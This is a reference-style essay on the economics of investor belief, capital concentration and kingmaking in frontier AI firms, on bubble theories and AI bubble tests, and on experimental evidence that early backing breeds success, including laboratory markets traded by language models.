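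Some evidence supports this. Chen's *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity* measures financing risk from 4.1 million news articles and uses shocks to the wider economy to isolate its effect. It finds that financing risk reduces innovation at recently funded startups, especially expensive and exploratory work, and slows their hiring.

Everyone expects everyone else to keep funding a perceived winner, so its staff stay, its buyers bid high, and each funding round looks safer than it would at a firm with equally good technology but a worse reputation.

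### A model of belief and capital

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf consider a firm with no rival, so their analysis doesn't show how one firm beats another. The following model, in which two firms compete for one market, is an illustration made for this reference, not a result from the literature. The leader is slightly better than its rival, and investors repeatedly revise their opinion of the leader's chances and divide their money between the two firms accordingly.

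Let o be the odds that investors give the leader. Odds of 1.5 mean a 60% chance against 40%. Investors split their capital in the same odds, so the leader gets $1.50 for every $1 that goes to the rival. Let q be the leader's advantage in quality, meaning its odds of winning if both firms had equal funds. Finally, let a be how strongly capital decides the contest. If twice the rival's money doubles a firm's odds, a is 1. If it multiplies them by only 1.41, a is 0.5, and if it multiplies them by four, a is 2. The leader's true odds, once the firms have received the money, are then

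new odds = q × o^a.

Take q = 1.2. If money made no difference (a = 0), the leader would win about 55% of the time. Now let a be 0.5 and suppose investors begin with no opinion, so o = 1. They split the money evenly, and the leader's odds are 1.2. They notice, and split the next round 1.2 to 1, which raises the odds to 1.2 × √1.2, or 1.31. The round after that raises them to 1.38. The steps get smaller and stop where the new odds equal the old ones:

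o = q × o^a, which gives o = q^(1/(1−a)).

At a = 0.5 the odds are 1.2², or 1.44 to 1, which is a 59% chance of winning. At a = 0.8 they are 1.2⁵, or 2.49 to 1, which is a 71% chance. Investors who believe the 71% figure are correct, so results will give them no reason to change their minds. But the firm's quality alone would give it only a 55% chance, and their own money adds the rest. Soros mostly leaves this self-fulfilling case aside.

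When a is below 1, the odds eventually settle at the same value whatever investors believed at the start. When a is exactly 1, each round multiplies the better firm's odds by 1.2, so it still wins in the end. When a is above 1, the result depends on which side of a tipping point the odds start. At a = 2, the tipping point is at odds of 1/1.2, or a 45.5% chance for the better firm. If investors start out giving the weaker firm more than a 54.5% chance, their money pushes it further ahead every round and it wins.

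| Leader's chance of winning (q = 1.2) | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 | a = 2 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' first opinion | 10% | 10% | 48% | 40% |
| After 1 round | 29% | 17% | 51% | 35% |
| After 2 rounds | 43% | 25% | 56% | 25% |
| After 3 rounds | 51% | 34% | 65% | 12% |
| After 4 rounds | 55% | 41% | 81% | 2% |

In the first two columns, investors badly underrate the better firm, but it recovers. At a = 0.8, however, it needs six rounds to become the favourite, and investors who give it a 17% chance may not fund it for that long. Financing risk can therefore make a temporary mistake permanent, even where capital's effect is too weak to create a tipping point.

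The model simplifies in several ways. Real investors often crowd into the favourite more heavily than its odds justify. Two real firms might share a market, or both fail because the technology disappoints. In the model, only the ratio of their funds matters, which leaves out the minimum a firm needs to compete at all. Quality and a are both fixed, although money can improve a product or make managers careless, and the tenth billion dollars probably achieves less than the first. The investors know q and a exactly and never receive surprising news. There are also no share prices, so the model can't show whether investors make a profit. They could pick the winner and help it win, but still lose money by paying too much for its shares.

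### What makes capital decisive

Economies of scale raise *a*. If a product costs $1 billion to develop and almost nothing to copy, a firm with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover that cost, and one with 10 million needs $100. Money that buys customers early therefore lowers the price at which the firm can survive. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) applies this to the large AI models that companies adapt to many tasks. Training one has a huge fixed cost, but answering each additional question costs little. The paper cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, which now looks small. By late 2026 Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. But a good part of that sum is the cost of serving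 customers, which grows with sales and so gives no advantage of scale.

Network effects do the same when a product becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone does. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in 1985 that customers choosing such a product have to guess how many others will choose it. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it may dominate for that reason alone. W. Brian Arthur explained in 1989 how chance can decide which technology wins. Suppose customers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Half value the first at $10 more than the second, the other half value the second at $10 more than the first, and each technology becomes worth $1 more with every customer who chooses it. Once one technology is more than ten customers ahead, even people who prefer the other choose the leader, so the lead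 never shrinks. The losing technology may have had more room to improve.

AI assistants have weaker network effects than telephones. A person who asks an assistant for help with a contract gains little if a neighbour uses the same one, although outside developers do build more software to work with popular models.

Scarcity matters more for AI. Demand for AI chips outstrips supply, as Epoch AI notes, and few people have trained a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time). A rich firm's purchases harm its rivals only when supply is limited, because each chip or researcher it secures is then one that a poorer firm goes without.

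Costs on this scale can also leave rivals without backers. In *Kingmaking*, Zava (2026) calculates from the distribution of fund sizes that doubling the cost of a first training run removes about two-thirds of the investors who could pay for it. If 90 funds could back a $250 million run, about 30 could back one at $500 million and 10 at $1 billion. A startup that needed $1 billion would then have no backers if those 10 funds declined.

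### What weakens it

Capital does less to determine which firm wins if rivals can copy the product cheaply. Epoch AI found that the best models people can download and run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep an advantage with a model it didn't improve. In our model, a year's head start is worth paying for only if the company can then keep its customers or pay for the next year's lead too.

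Falling costs shorten the head start further. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report Epoch AI's estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

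Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology take it away. They also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented that AI companies have been running large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the price cut. If so, some of the evidence that capital decides little comes from companies using investors' money to win customers by selling below cost.

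Cheaper AI doesn't necessarily hurt the leading companies. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that freely downloadable models are less of a threat than they seem, because the frontier companies' own models keep getting cheaper for the same quality. The science-test example supports this, since both models came from OpenAI. But a company that undercuts its own product earns less for each answer and has to sell far more of them to recover what it spent.

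Staying at the frontier, however, has become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, a little slower than Epoch AI's figure, but finds that running the newest models has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

Capital also matters less when customers can switch easily, because a firm that attracts them with low prices loses them when a competitor charges less. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, sees limited appeal in subscribing or staying loyal to one vendor when prices drop this fast. Switching is probably easiest for a programmer who sends questions to a model through a standard connection, and hardest for a hospital that has spent a year testing one model with its own records.

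The leading models are also close in quality. Stanford HAI's yearly AI index (2026) reports ratings based on people's votes between models. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. By the chess rating formula, a 22-point gap means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, which is odds of 1.14, less than the 1.2 in the model above. Winning votes isn't the same as winning a market, but with a gap this small, a modest difference in money, reputation or sales staff could outweigh the difference in quality.

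The size of *a* for AI companies seems to depend on whether a company is already at the frontier. A startup that can't raise hundreds of millions of dollars can't train a frontier model, however good its ideas, so capital is close to decisive for entry. Among the few companies that can afford to train one, extra money has bought shorter leads, and *a* is unlikely to be far above 1 because the lead has already passed from one company to another. But none of them can stop spending, because a lead fades within a year or so. A company that relied on investors' money and lost their confidence would soon drop out of the race, whereas Google can pay for its models from its other businesses. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's terms, Google is the investor who never needs other investors. Investors' belief probably affects which companies stay in the race more than which of them leads it.

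### Kingmaking

Venture investors sometimes try to settle the contest early by kingmaking, which means putting so much money into one young firm that customers, recruits and other investors take it for the winner. In *Kingmaking Is How VCs Try to Buy Winners*, the venture investor Brett Calhoun describes how capital sends a signal, which shapes belief, which in turn changes behaviour. He accepts that this can work under certain conditions, and that firms in frontier AI, defence and some infrastructure need the money up front because they can't start small. But he thinks investors more often use capital as a weapon, to subsidise growth and make a firm look inevitable before it has earned that reputation.

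Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *The political economy of venture capital* summarises research by David Kampmann, who argues that venture capital has followed a winners-take-all logic since 2010, before the AI boom. AI has raised the sums. Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026), who work at the venture firm Creandum, report that venture investors put $300 billion into companies in the first quarter of 2026, including $188 billion into OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless-taxi company Waymo. Investors may simply have agreed about which firms were best, so this concentration doesn't prove kingmaking.

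Kingmakers divide money more unequally than their beliefs alone would justify, and the model of belief and capital shows why that might work. When a = 0.8, the better firm normally recovers from a bad start. But if investors who think one firm is three times as likely to win give it about five times the money (3 to the power of 1.5), the exponent in the formula rises from 0.8 to 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, and a tipping point appears. The weaker firm then wins if investors start out believing it has more than about a 71% chance, so kingmakers could make the wrong firm win, though they would have to do a lot of persuading.

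Firms persuade people that they will win partly through headline valuations. Ineffable Intelligence, which the former Google DeepMind scientist David Silver founded to build AI that learns without human data, had no product or revenue when it announced a $1.1 billion funding round at a $5.1 billion valuation. A Forbes report republished by Huxiu as *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026) describes how the round worked. Sequoia and others first invested $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million, excluding the new money. About a month later, investors again including Sequoia put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion on the same basis, more than 70 times as high.

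If the company issued no other shares in between, the first $11 million bought 13% of the enlarged company, worth about $670 million at the new price. The two instalments together bought about 35% for $1.11 billion, which implies an average valuation of $3.2 billion, well below the $5.1 billion in the headlines. A person familiar with the deal told Forbes that most of Sequoia's money went in at the higher price, so its average price was higher than the first instalment suggests.

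A headline valuation of $5.1 billion helps the founder recruit and raise the next round. It also gives outsiders the impression that a famous fund valued the whole company at that price from the start. This may hurt people who join after the announcement. Startups often pay staff partly in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Huxiu reports that new employees' price tends to be closer to the headline than to the average, so they take more risk for less possible gain. Brendan Foody, the head of the AI company Mercor, called the practice a Sequoia scam, but added that leading funds commonly do the same. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, called that unfair because the later investors chose to pay a price far above what the early ones would have accepted. His argument is reasonable for the investors, who could examine the terms, but less convincing for an engineer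 who took a job after reading the headline.

Kingmaking can also fail because investors back different firms. If three groups of investors each choose a different firm in the same market, the money is again split almost evenly, the firms bid up the price of staff and chips, and customers still decide which firm wins. The strategy works only if most investors back the same firm, or if the unfunded rivals run out of money before anyone has compared the products.

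Choosing winners this early may lead to worse choices. Zava points out that a small group of funds selects the firms before any customer has expressed a view. Fewer judges are better only if their skill makes up for the lost variety of opinion. Suppose nine investors each judge a startup correctly 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time, which beats a single expert who is right 70% of the time. If all nine think alike, they are right only 60% of the time, worse than the expert. Venture investors talk to each other constantly and chase the same deals, so leaving the choice to a few of them may lose less information than it seems.

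The size of the investments is a more serious objection. A firm that receives several years' money at once is safe from financing risk, but its investors can no longer stop funding it if the early results are bad. Zava expects that when funds rush to invest large sums, the startups they back will fail no more often, but later and on a larger scale. Zava sees more promise in widening access to compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that AI models need, than in regulating the investors. A startup that could get the chips without first raising hundreds of millions of dollars would have a chance to show customers a product before the funds had chosen a winner.

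## Why investors buy at prices they doubt

The model of belief and capital assumes that investors fund a firm according to its chance of winning. But an investor who thinks a $100 share is worth $60 may still buy it, expecting to sell it for $110. If enough investors reason this way, the price stays high and the firm can sell new shares at that price. A perceived winner can then raise money from people who mostly think it is overpriced. Economists have described several ways this could happen, which differ mainly in who has to be mistaken.

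### A price that has to keep rising

Suppose a share pays a dividend of $3 a year forever and investors can earn 5% elsewhere. The share is worth $60, because $3 is 5% of $60. If it costs $100, a buyer needs to earn $5 in the first year to match that 5%. The dividend provides $3, so the price has to rise by $2. The part of the price that dividends don't justify then grows from $40 to $42, and it has to reach $44.10 the following year. As long as everyone expects this to continue, every buyer earns a normal return, so nobody has made a mistake by paying more than $60.

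This is a rational bubble. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) states that, in general, the unjustified part of the price must grow at the return investors require for as long as it survives. In 1982, Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson added the risk of a crash. If the $40 has a 10% chance of vanishing each year, buyers need a larger gain in the years when it doesn't, so the price has to reach $106.67 after one year instead of $102. If the bubble lasted ten years, the share would cost about $247 and still be worth $60.

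Buying in the hope of reselling at a higher price requires that there always be another buyer. If everyone knows the price can never exceed $1,000, nobody will pay $1,000 in the hope of selling for more. Nobody will then pay slightly less either, and the same reasoning repeats until the price is back to $60. Jean Tirole showed in 1985 that a bubble can last if the economy grows at least as fast as the bubble, because each generation of savers can then afford to buy from the one before. This probably applies better to gold than to a single company, which can't outgrow its customers' budgets for long. The theory also doesn't explain how the extra $40 got into the price.

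### Selling to a more optimistic buyer

Michael Harrison and David Kreps (1978) dropped the assumption that investors agree. In lecture slides on bubbles, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier groups their model with one by José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong (2003), in which investors disagree because each trusts their own information too much.

Suppose a firm will test its product next year. Two groups of investors both value a share at $50 today, but they will interpret the result differently. One group will then value it at $60 and the other at $40, and each group is equally likely to be the optimistic one. An investor who had to keep the share would pay $50, but one who can resell it will either value it at $60 next year or sell it to somebody who does. Ignoring interest, both groups will therefore pay $60 today, though neither thinks the firm's earnings justify more than $50.

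The extra $10 is the value of being able to resell. It grows with disagreement. If the two groups were going to value the share at $80 and $20, they would pay $80 today, although the average opinion would still be $50. Shares in a new technology that people understand badly can therefore be expensive just because people disagree about what they are worth.

The model assumes that optimists have enough money to buy all the shares and that pessimists can't sell short. Investors can short many listed companies, but a pessimist about a startup can usually only decline to buy. But startup shares are also hard to resell, which makes the resale option worth less.

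### Buying ahead of the crowd

In a 1990 model by Bradford De Long and three co-authors, some investors buy only because the price has risen. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) explains how better-informed traders exploit these investors.

Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $20 to $22, and that tomorrow trend followers will push the price above $22 by half of today's price rise. If the price rises only to $22 today, it will reach $23 tomorrow. Speculators who foresee this buy today and drive the price to $23. The trend followers now see a rise of $3, so tomorrow they push the price to $23.50, and the speculators sell to them. When the price returns to $22, the trend followers bear the loss.

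The speculators knew the true value throughout, but their buying still raised the peak price by 50 cents. Defenders of efficient markets had expected such traders to correct prices. Early backers of a startup make a similar bet if they count on a jump in its valuation to attract later investors. The bet fails if the trend followers learn from their losses or never invest.

### Waiting for others to sell

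Sceptics who together own enough shares to end a bubble may each prefer to wait before selling. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, attribute this delay to the sceptics' inability to coordinate their sales.

Suppose ten funds notice, one each month, that a $100 share is worth only $60. The price will collapse once four of them have sold, and only those four will get the high price. If all ten noticed on the same day and knew that the others had too, each would rush to be among the first four, and the bubble would burst at once. But because they notice in different months, a fund that has just noticed can't tell whether it is the first or the ninth to do so.

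When the price is rising by 5% a month, a fund that waits another month earns $5 if there is no crash and loses $40 if there is. Waiting pays as long as the fund puts the chance of a crash that month below 5/45, or about 11%. The price can therefore keep rising after most of the funds know it is too high, as in Soros's twilight period. At $200, waiting a month would earn $10 or lose $140, so even a 7% chance of a crash would be a reason to sell.

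Public news can matter more than its content justifies. An announcement that contains nothing new to the funds can still cause a crash, because each fund knows that the others have just heard it too.

The funds also need somebody to sell to. Levin (2006) points out in lecture notes on the model that rational traders who start from the same beliefs can't sustain a speculative bubble among themselves, even if they have different information. Abreu and Brunnermeier's bubble therefore depends on less rational buyers, but the well-informed funds let it last.

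### Fear of lagging behind

Most professional investors manage other people's money, and their clients can leave. Suppose a manager gives technology shares a 60% chance of falling by 30% next year and a 40% chance of rising by 30%. The expected loss is 6%, but all the manager's competitors own these shares, so a manager who avoids them could lose clients if they rise.

| Change in the manager's client money | Shares fall (60%) | Shares rise (40%) | Average |
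|---|---|---|---|
| Manager holds the shares, like everyone else | −5% | 0% | −3% |
| Manager avoids them | +10% | −40% | −10% |

A manager who cares about keeping clients will buy the shares. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that the need to keep clients stops well-informed managers from betting against mispricing, because their clients can leave before they turn out to be right.

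Brunnermeier and Nagel describe two managers who faced this choice. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy into the internet boom and sold almost all of Tiger's technology shares in 1999. Early that year, Soros's firm predicted a fall. Stanley Druckenmiller, its chief investment officer, later said that they had been "too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble". In the third quarter, the firm raised technology from less than 20% of its share portfolio to about 60%.

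Clients withdrew about a quarter of the money in Tiger's Jaguar Fund in the last three months of 1999, even though Tiger had just made withdrawals slower. In March 2000, the month technology shares peaked, Robertson announced that the fund would close. Soros's Quantum Fund attracted new money during the boom and lost some afterwards, but it survived. Two funds are too few to establish a rule, but other studies have found that clients also leave mutual funds and hedge funds after poor results. Venture capital funds usually lock up their clients' money for about ten years, so their managers are more likely to feel pressure from clients when they raise the next fund.

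### Hedge funds in the dot-com boom

Brunnermeier and Nagel collected the quarterly shareholdings that 53 hedge-fund managers reported to the US regulator from 1998 to 2000. They defined technology shares as the 20% of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. The prices of these shares quadrupled in about two years, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of 2000. In their slides, Brunnermeier and Nagel cite an estimate that internet share prices implied earnings growth of about 3,000% in ten years, even if the firms already had ordinary profit margins and investors required no return.

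The funds did not bet against these prices. At the peak in March 2000, technology made up 31% of their share portfolios, compared with 21% of the market as a whole. They had bought heavily in the third quarter of 1999, just before the final surge, raising the proportion from 16% to 29%. The filings leave out short positions, but the funds' returns rose and fell with technology shares, so short positions were not cancelling out their holdings.

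The managers also tended to sell in time. On average they owned 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its shares peaked, and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by 4.5% in the following quarter, while copying their other holdings gave almost no advantage. If the managers had simply believed in the internet, they would probably not have timed their sales so well. But the data cover only 12 quarters, and the 4.5% result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

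These managers owned only about 0.3% of US shares, so they could hardly have inflated the market alone. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris, Shu and Topaloglu, 2011) found that institutions bought more of the newly available technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. After that, institutions sold broadly while individuals bought even faster, much as Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts. It is harder to tell how many of those institutions doubted the prices while buying and how many changed their minds in March.

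### People and language models in laboratory markets

In a laboratory market, the experimenters know what a share is worth. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams found in 1988 that even when everyone knew what dividends to expect, people bid prices far above that value, and the prices then crashed.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran a version with both people and language models. Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash, which earned 5% a round. A share paid 0.4 or 1 each round with equal probability, and after 30 rounds the experimenters bought it back for 14. Since the average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, a share was worth 14 throughout. They ran 19 markets of people and, for each of six models, three markets in which 20 copies of that model traded with one another. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used almost the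 same market, with 20 rounds and 14 models.

| Traders | Experiment | Typical gap between the price and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Henning and colleagues | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Ouyang and Sui | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.03 |

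(The gap is the square root of the average squared difference.) None of these models came close to the human average, but they differed greatly from one another, even the two versions of Llama.

In Ouyang and Sui's study, the average price across all the models rose above 14 and then fell back. After a 10% rise, agents typically forecast a further rise of about 6% over the next ten rounds, although nothing about the share had changed. During bubbles, they wrote in their private notes about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Instructions that discouraged these habits made bubbles smaller, and instructions that encouraged them made bubbles larger, so the notes probably reflect at least part of how the agents traded.

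One of Hommes's forecasting experiments, published with co-authors in 2008, uses the share from the rational-bubble example. The price in each round is

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

Participants earn money for accurate forecasts and nothing for a forecast that misses by more than 7. If the price is 300 because everyone expects 312 next, a participant who forecasts 60, the true value, earns nothing. A forecast of 312 earns money as long as everyone else keeps expecting the price's gap above 60 to grow by 5% a round.

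Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated this experiment with 15 language models, six agents to a market. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. When all six agents used the same model, the price settled at 60 with some advanced models, while others produced bubbles like those of human groups. Markets that mixed models were unpredictable. The same set-up could stay near 60 in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next. This sometimes happened when only a minority of the agents used bubble-prone models.

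Advanced models that had settled on 60 when grouped with models of the same kind began following trends when the other agents did. Gemini 3 Flash apparently reasoned about what the others would forecast, which increased its earnings and made the market less stable. The speculators in De Long's model similarly push the price away from the true value even though they know it.

These experiments are famous, so a model that prices the share correctly may be repeating an answer from its training data. All the models are also older than the best ones of late 2026.

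### A boom without a bubble

A boom and crash can also happen when every investor correctly believes the price is justified. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed this in 2009 with a model in which investors gradually learn how productive a new technology is.

While only a few small firms use the technology, investors can spread the risk of its failure across many holdings, so they accept a low return. If the whole economy adopts it, a disappointment would hurt all their holdings at once, so they demand a higher return. Suppose they require 5% in the first case and 10% in the second. A firm they expect to earn $5 a year is worth $100 at 5%. Good results raise the forecast to $8 a year, which is worth $160 at 5% and $80 at 10%. If investors think wide adoption has a 10% chance, they pay roughly $152. When adoption becomes certain, the price falls to $80, even though the technology has succeeded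 and the earnings forecast is still $8.

Investors in this model do not expect the fall. People see the pattern when they look back at the technologies that changed the economy, because those are the ones whose prices rose on good news and then fell as the technologies were widely adopted. Wang and Chen think this explains AI better than simple irrationality does. They also cite research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a sharp rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but doesn't reliably predict low average returns. Buying into a boom is therefore not always foolish. The hedge funds' well-timed sales count somewhat against Pástor and Veronesi's account of the dot-com years, since investors in that account have no overpriced shares to sell to others.

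### Testing AI shares for a bubble

Wang and Chen propose combining several kinds of evidence, because each can mistake something else for a bubble.

| Evidence | Sign of a bubble | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings | The price is far above their value | The analyst expected too little growth |
| Explosive prices | The price rises faster the higher it gets | Earnings are growing in the same way |
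| Fitted curves | Growth accelerates, with ever quicker swings | The fit depends on the period chosen |
| Publicity and share sales | They outpace earnings | There is real news to report |
| Payback on investment | Revenue can't cover chips and data centres | Spending comes years before revenue |

The payback calculation depends heavily on assumptions, such as how long the equipment lasts. A $100 billion data centre that costs $10 billion a year to run, and whose investors require a 10% annual return, has to earn $40 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years and $53 billion if it lasts three.

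Wang and Chen judge from published evidence, without running any of these tests, that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They think prices are best supported at the big chip suppliers, which already earn large profits. They see more risk among private model developers, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, tested the prices of 12 AI-related shares for explosive growth from 2022 to 2026, using a method that allows for changing volatility. They found it in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. The episodes at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in autumn 2025 and were still under way when the data ended. They found no explosive growth in the Nasdaq index from 2020 to 2026.

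An older test flagged 11 of the 12 shares. Sarkar and Wells call that result implausible, which is a weak reason to reject the test, although their own test also did better on simulated data. They set the threshold so that a share with no bubble would cross it about one time in ten, so luck alone would produce about one false alarm among the 12 shares. But they chose the 12 from the most valuable companies in March 2026, and companies usually become that valuable because their shares have risen sharply.

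Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show that a successful technology can easily look like a bubble. They simulated markets in which a new technology raised dividend growth for a while and nobody speculated. They then applied a test that central banks use, which should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. It found a bubble in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to prices relative to dividends.

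They then estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with productivity, IT investment and patents from 2006 to 2019, and used this to predict the index for 2020 to 2025. The real index averaged about 17% below the prediction, and the difference between them showed no explosive growth. The ordinary test had found none in those years either. For the dot-com boom, some explosive growth remained from December 1999 to March 2000, but the result was weak and disappeared when they used a different estimation period.

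The prediction for the AI years depends on the relationship between technology investment and share prices, which has been unstable. Technology investment that was 1% higher was associated with a share index about 0.5% higher in 1975 to 1990, and about 2.1% higher in 2006 to 2019. Using the later figure, a surge in technology spending would justify a very large rise in share prices.

High share prices may also have caused part of that surge. They help firms pay for equipment and research, which the method then counts as fundamentals. If enthusiasm raises the index by 40%, and the resulting investment and patents raise the predicted index by 30%, only about 10% is left for the test to detect. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their finding for the AI years as a limit on how much explosive growth remains unexplained, and say it can't rule out speculation.

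## Evidence that early backing causes later success

Firms that raise a lot of money tend to do better than firms that don't, but that doesn't show that the money helped, because investors try to pick good firms. Suppose there are 100 startups, half of them good and half poor. With or without investors' money, a good one succeeds 40% of the time and a poor one 10%. Investors fund 40 of the good startups and 10 of the poor ones. On average, 17 of the 50 funded startups succeed, against 8 of the 50 others, even though the money made no difference.

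To measure how early backing affects later success, researchers need some backing that is unrelated to the recipient's quality. The cleanest way to get it is to assign backing at random.

### Gifts to randomly chosen projects

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, people ask the public to pledge money to their projects, usually in return for a product or a thank-you rather than shares. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three co-authors chose 200 new projects that nobody had funded yet and gave money to a random 100 of them. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) quotes their results. Of the projects that received this money, 70% later attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of the rest. They also received more later donations on average, 2.49 compared with 1.11.

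In a second experiment, on projects with goals of up to $5,000, they varied the size of the gift.

| Gift | Projects that later attracted a donor |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 1% of the goal, from one donor | 74% |
| 4% of the goal, from four donors | 87% |

The first donor added 42 percentage points. The next three together added 13, which could be due to chance. Soong Moon Kang, one of the experimenters, said in *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) that the initial boost is what matters, and that help does much more for people who start with very little.

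One per cent of $5,000 is $50, which can't have made a project noticeably better. The gift must have worked mainly as a sign that a stranger thought the project worth backing. The experiment therefore separates the effect of belief from almost all the effects of spending the money.

The results can be loosely compared with the model of belief and capital. Going from one donor to four multiplied the money by four and the odds of attracting another donor by about 2.4. That corresponds to an *a* of about 0.6, well below the level at which a tipping point appears. Kickstarter projects don't compete in a single market, so this estimate is only a rough guide. But van de Rijt and his co-authors similarly concluded that early luck alone may not be able to produce runaway inequality between projects of equal quality.

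The effect also varied from site to site. On Epinions, a product review site, the experimenters rated some reviews "very helpful", and two weeks later those reviews had received an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, against 11.4 for the rest. Adding a dozen signatures to petitions on Change.org had a smaller effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues ran another petition experiment in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, using 400 petitions and a wider range of added signatures. Petitions given more signatures attracted more real ones, but the effect was small.

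The main weakness of the Kickstarter experiments is that they measured whether a project attracted another donor, not whether it reached its goal, let alone made a product that people want. A project with two or three donations is still far from being funded. Kickstarter donors also decide based on a web page, whereas a venture investor can look at the accounts and talk to customers.

### Venture firms that were lucky early

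A record of success can also attract better opportunities. In *The persistent effect of initial success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) studied this among venture capital firms, so the early winners are investors rather than startups. A venture firm does best when one of its startups first sells shares on a stock exchange, in an initial public offering (IPO). Each additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate up to 8% higher among its later investments.

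The 8% advantage is relative to a rate of about 20%, so it amounts to roughly 1.5 percentage points. In the 2018 working paper, Nanda and colleagues studied investments that American venture firms made in American startups between 1961 and 2008, and followed the outcomes until 2016. About half of the advantage came from the kinds of startup that the firms backed. Among investments in the same year, state, industry and stage of growth, an extra early IPO was associated with an advantage of only about 0.8 points.

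Nanda and colleagues then tried to separate luck from skill. If a firm made its first ten investments in Californian software just before a boom, and everybody else who invested there at that time also did well, the firm's record is weak evidence of its own judgement. The researchers therefore replaced each firm's early record with the record of other investors in the same places and years. This predicted the firm's later success about as well as its own record had. Firms with a lucky start were also no better than others at spotting booms when they moved into industries and regions that were new to them.

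The lucky firms got into different deals afterwards. For each early success, they had about 4% more co-investors in later rounds, and they put less of their money into startups' first rounds, when prospects are hardest to judge. Founders and other investors apparently took the early record as a sign of ability and invited them into deals. Changes like these accounted for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained when comparing investments of the same kind.

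The advantage was small. Each lucky early IPO raised the chance that a later investment would go public by 0.8 percentage points, which adds up to less than half an extra IPO over fifty later investments. Little or none of the advantage was left by a firm's sixtieth startup. An average fund invests in about 18 startups, so a good start helps into the third or fourth fund, which can take a decade or more to reach.

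Nanda and colleagues couldn't see which deals each firm was offered, so they inferred better access from the deals it made. Their test of luck would also mislead if the more skilful firms had concentrated in the promising sectors from the beginning, although the result held when they allowed for a fair amount of this. They counted IPOs and sales of startups, not profits, so they could have missed skill at putting more money into the best startups and abandoning the rest.

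The more important limitation for an expected winner is that other investors would probably have funded the good startups anyway. The lucky venture firm gains a place in the deal that another firm would have had, and nothing in the study suggests that the startups did better because the lucky firm invested instead.

### Whether share prices move investment

Firms listed on a stock exchange provide much larger samples, but researchers cannot assign share prices at random. *When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) therefore compares firms that need to sell shares with firms that don't. A firm that must sell shares to pay for a factory has to consider its share price when it decides whether to build, while a firm with plenty of cash and no debt can ignore it. So if prices themselves affect investment, the effect should be larger for firms that need to sell shares.

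Baker and colleagues studied 52,101 yearly observations of listed firms from 1980 to 1999. They used cash, cash flow, dividends and debt to rank the firms by how much they seemed to depend on selling shares. Each extra dollar of market value was associated with 1.2 cents more spending on buildings and equipment the following year among the least dependent fifth of firms, and 3.3 cents more among the most dependent fifth.

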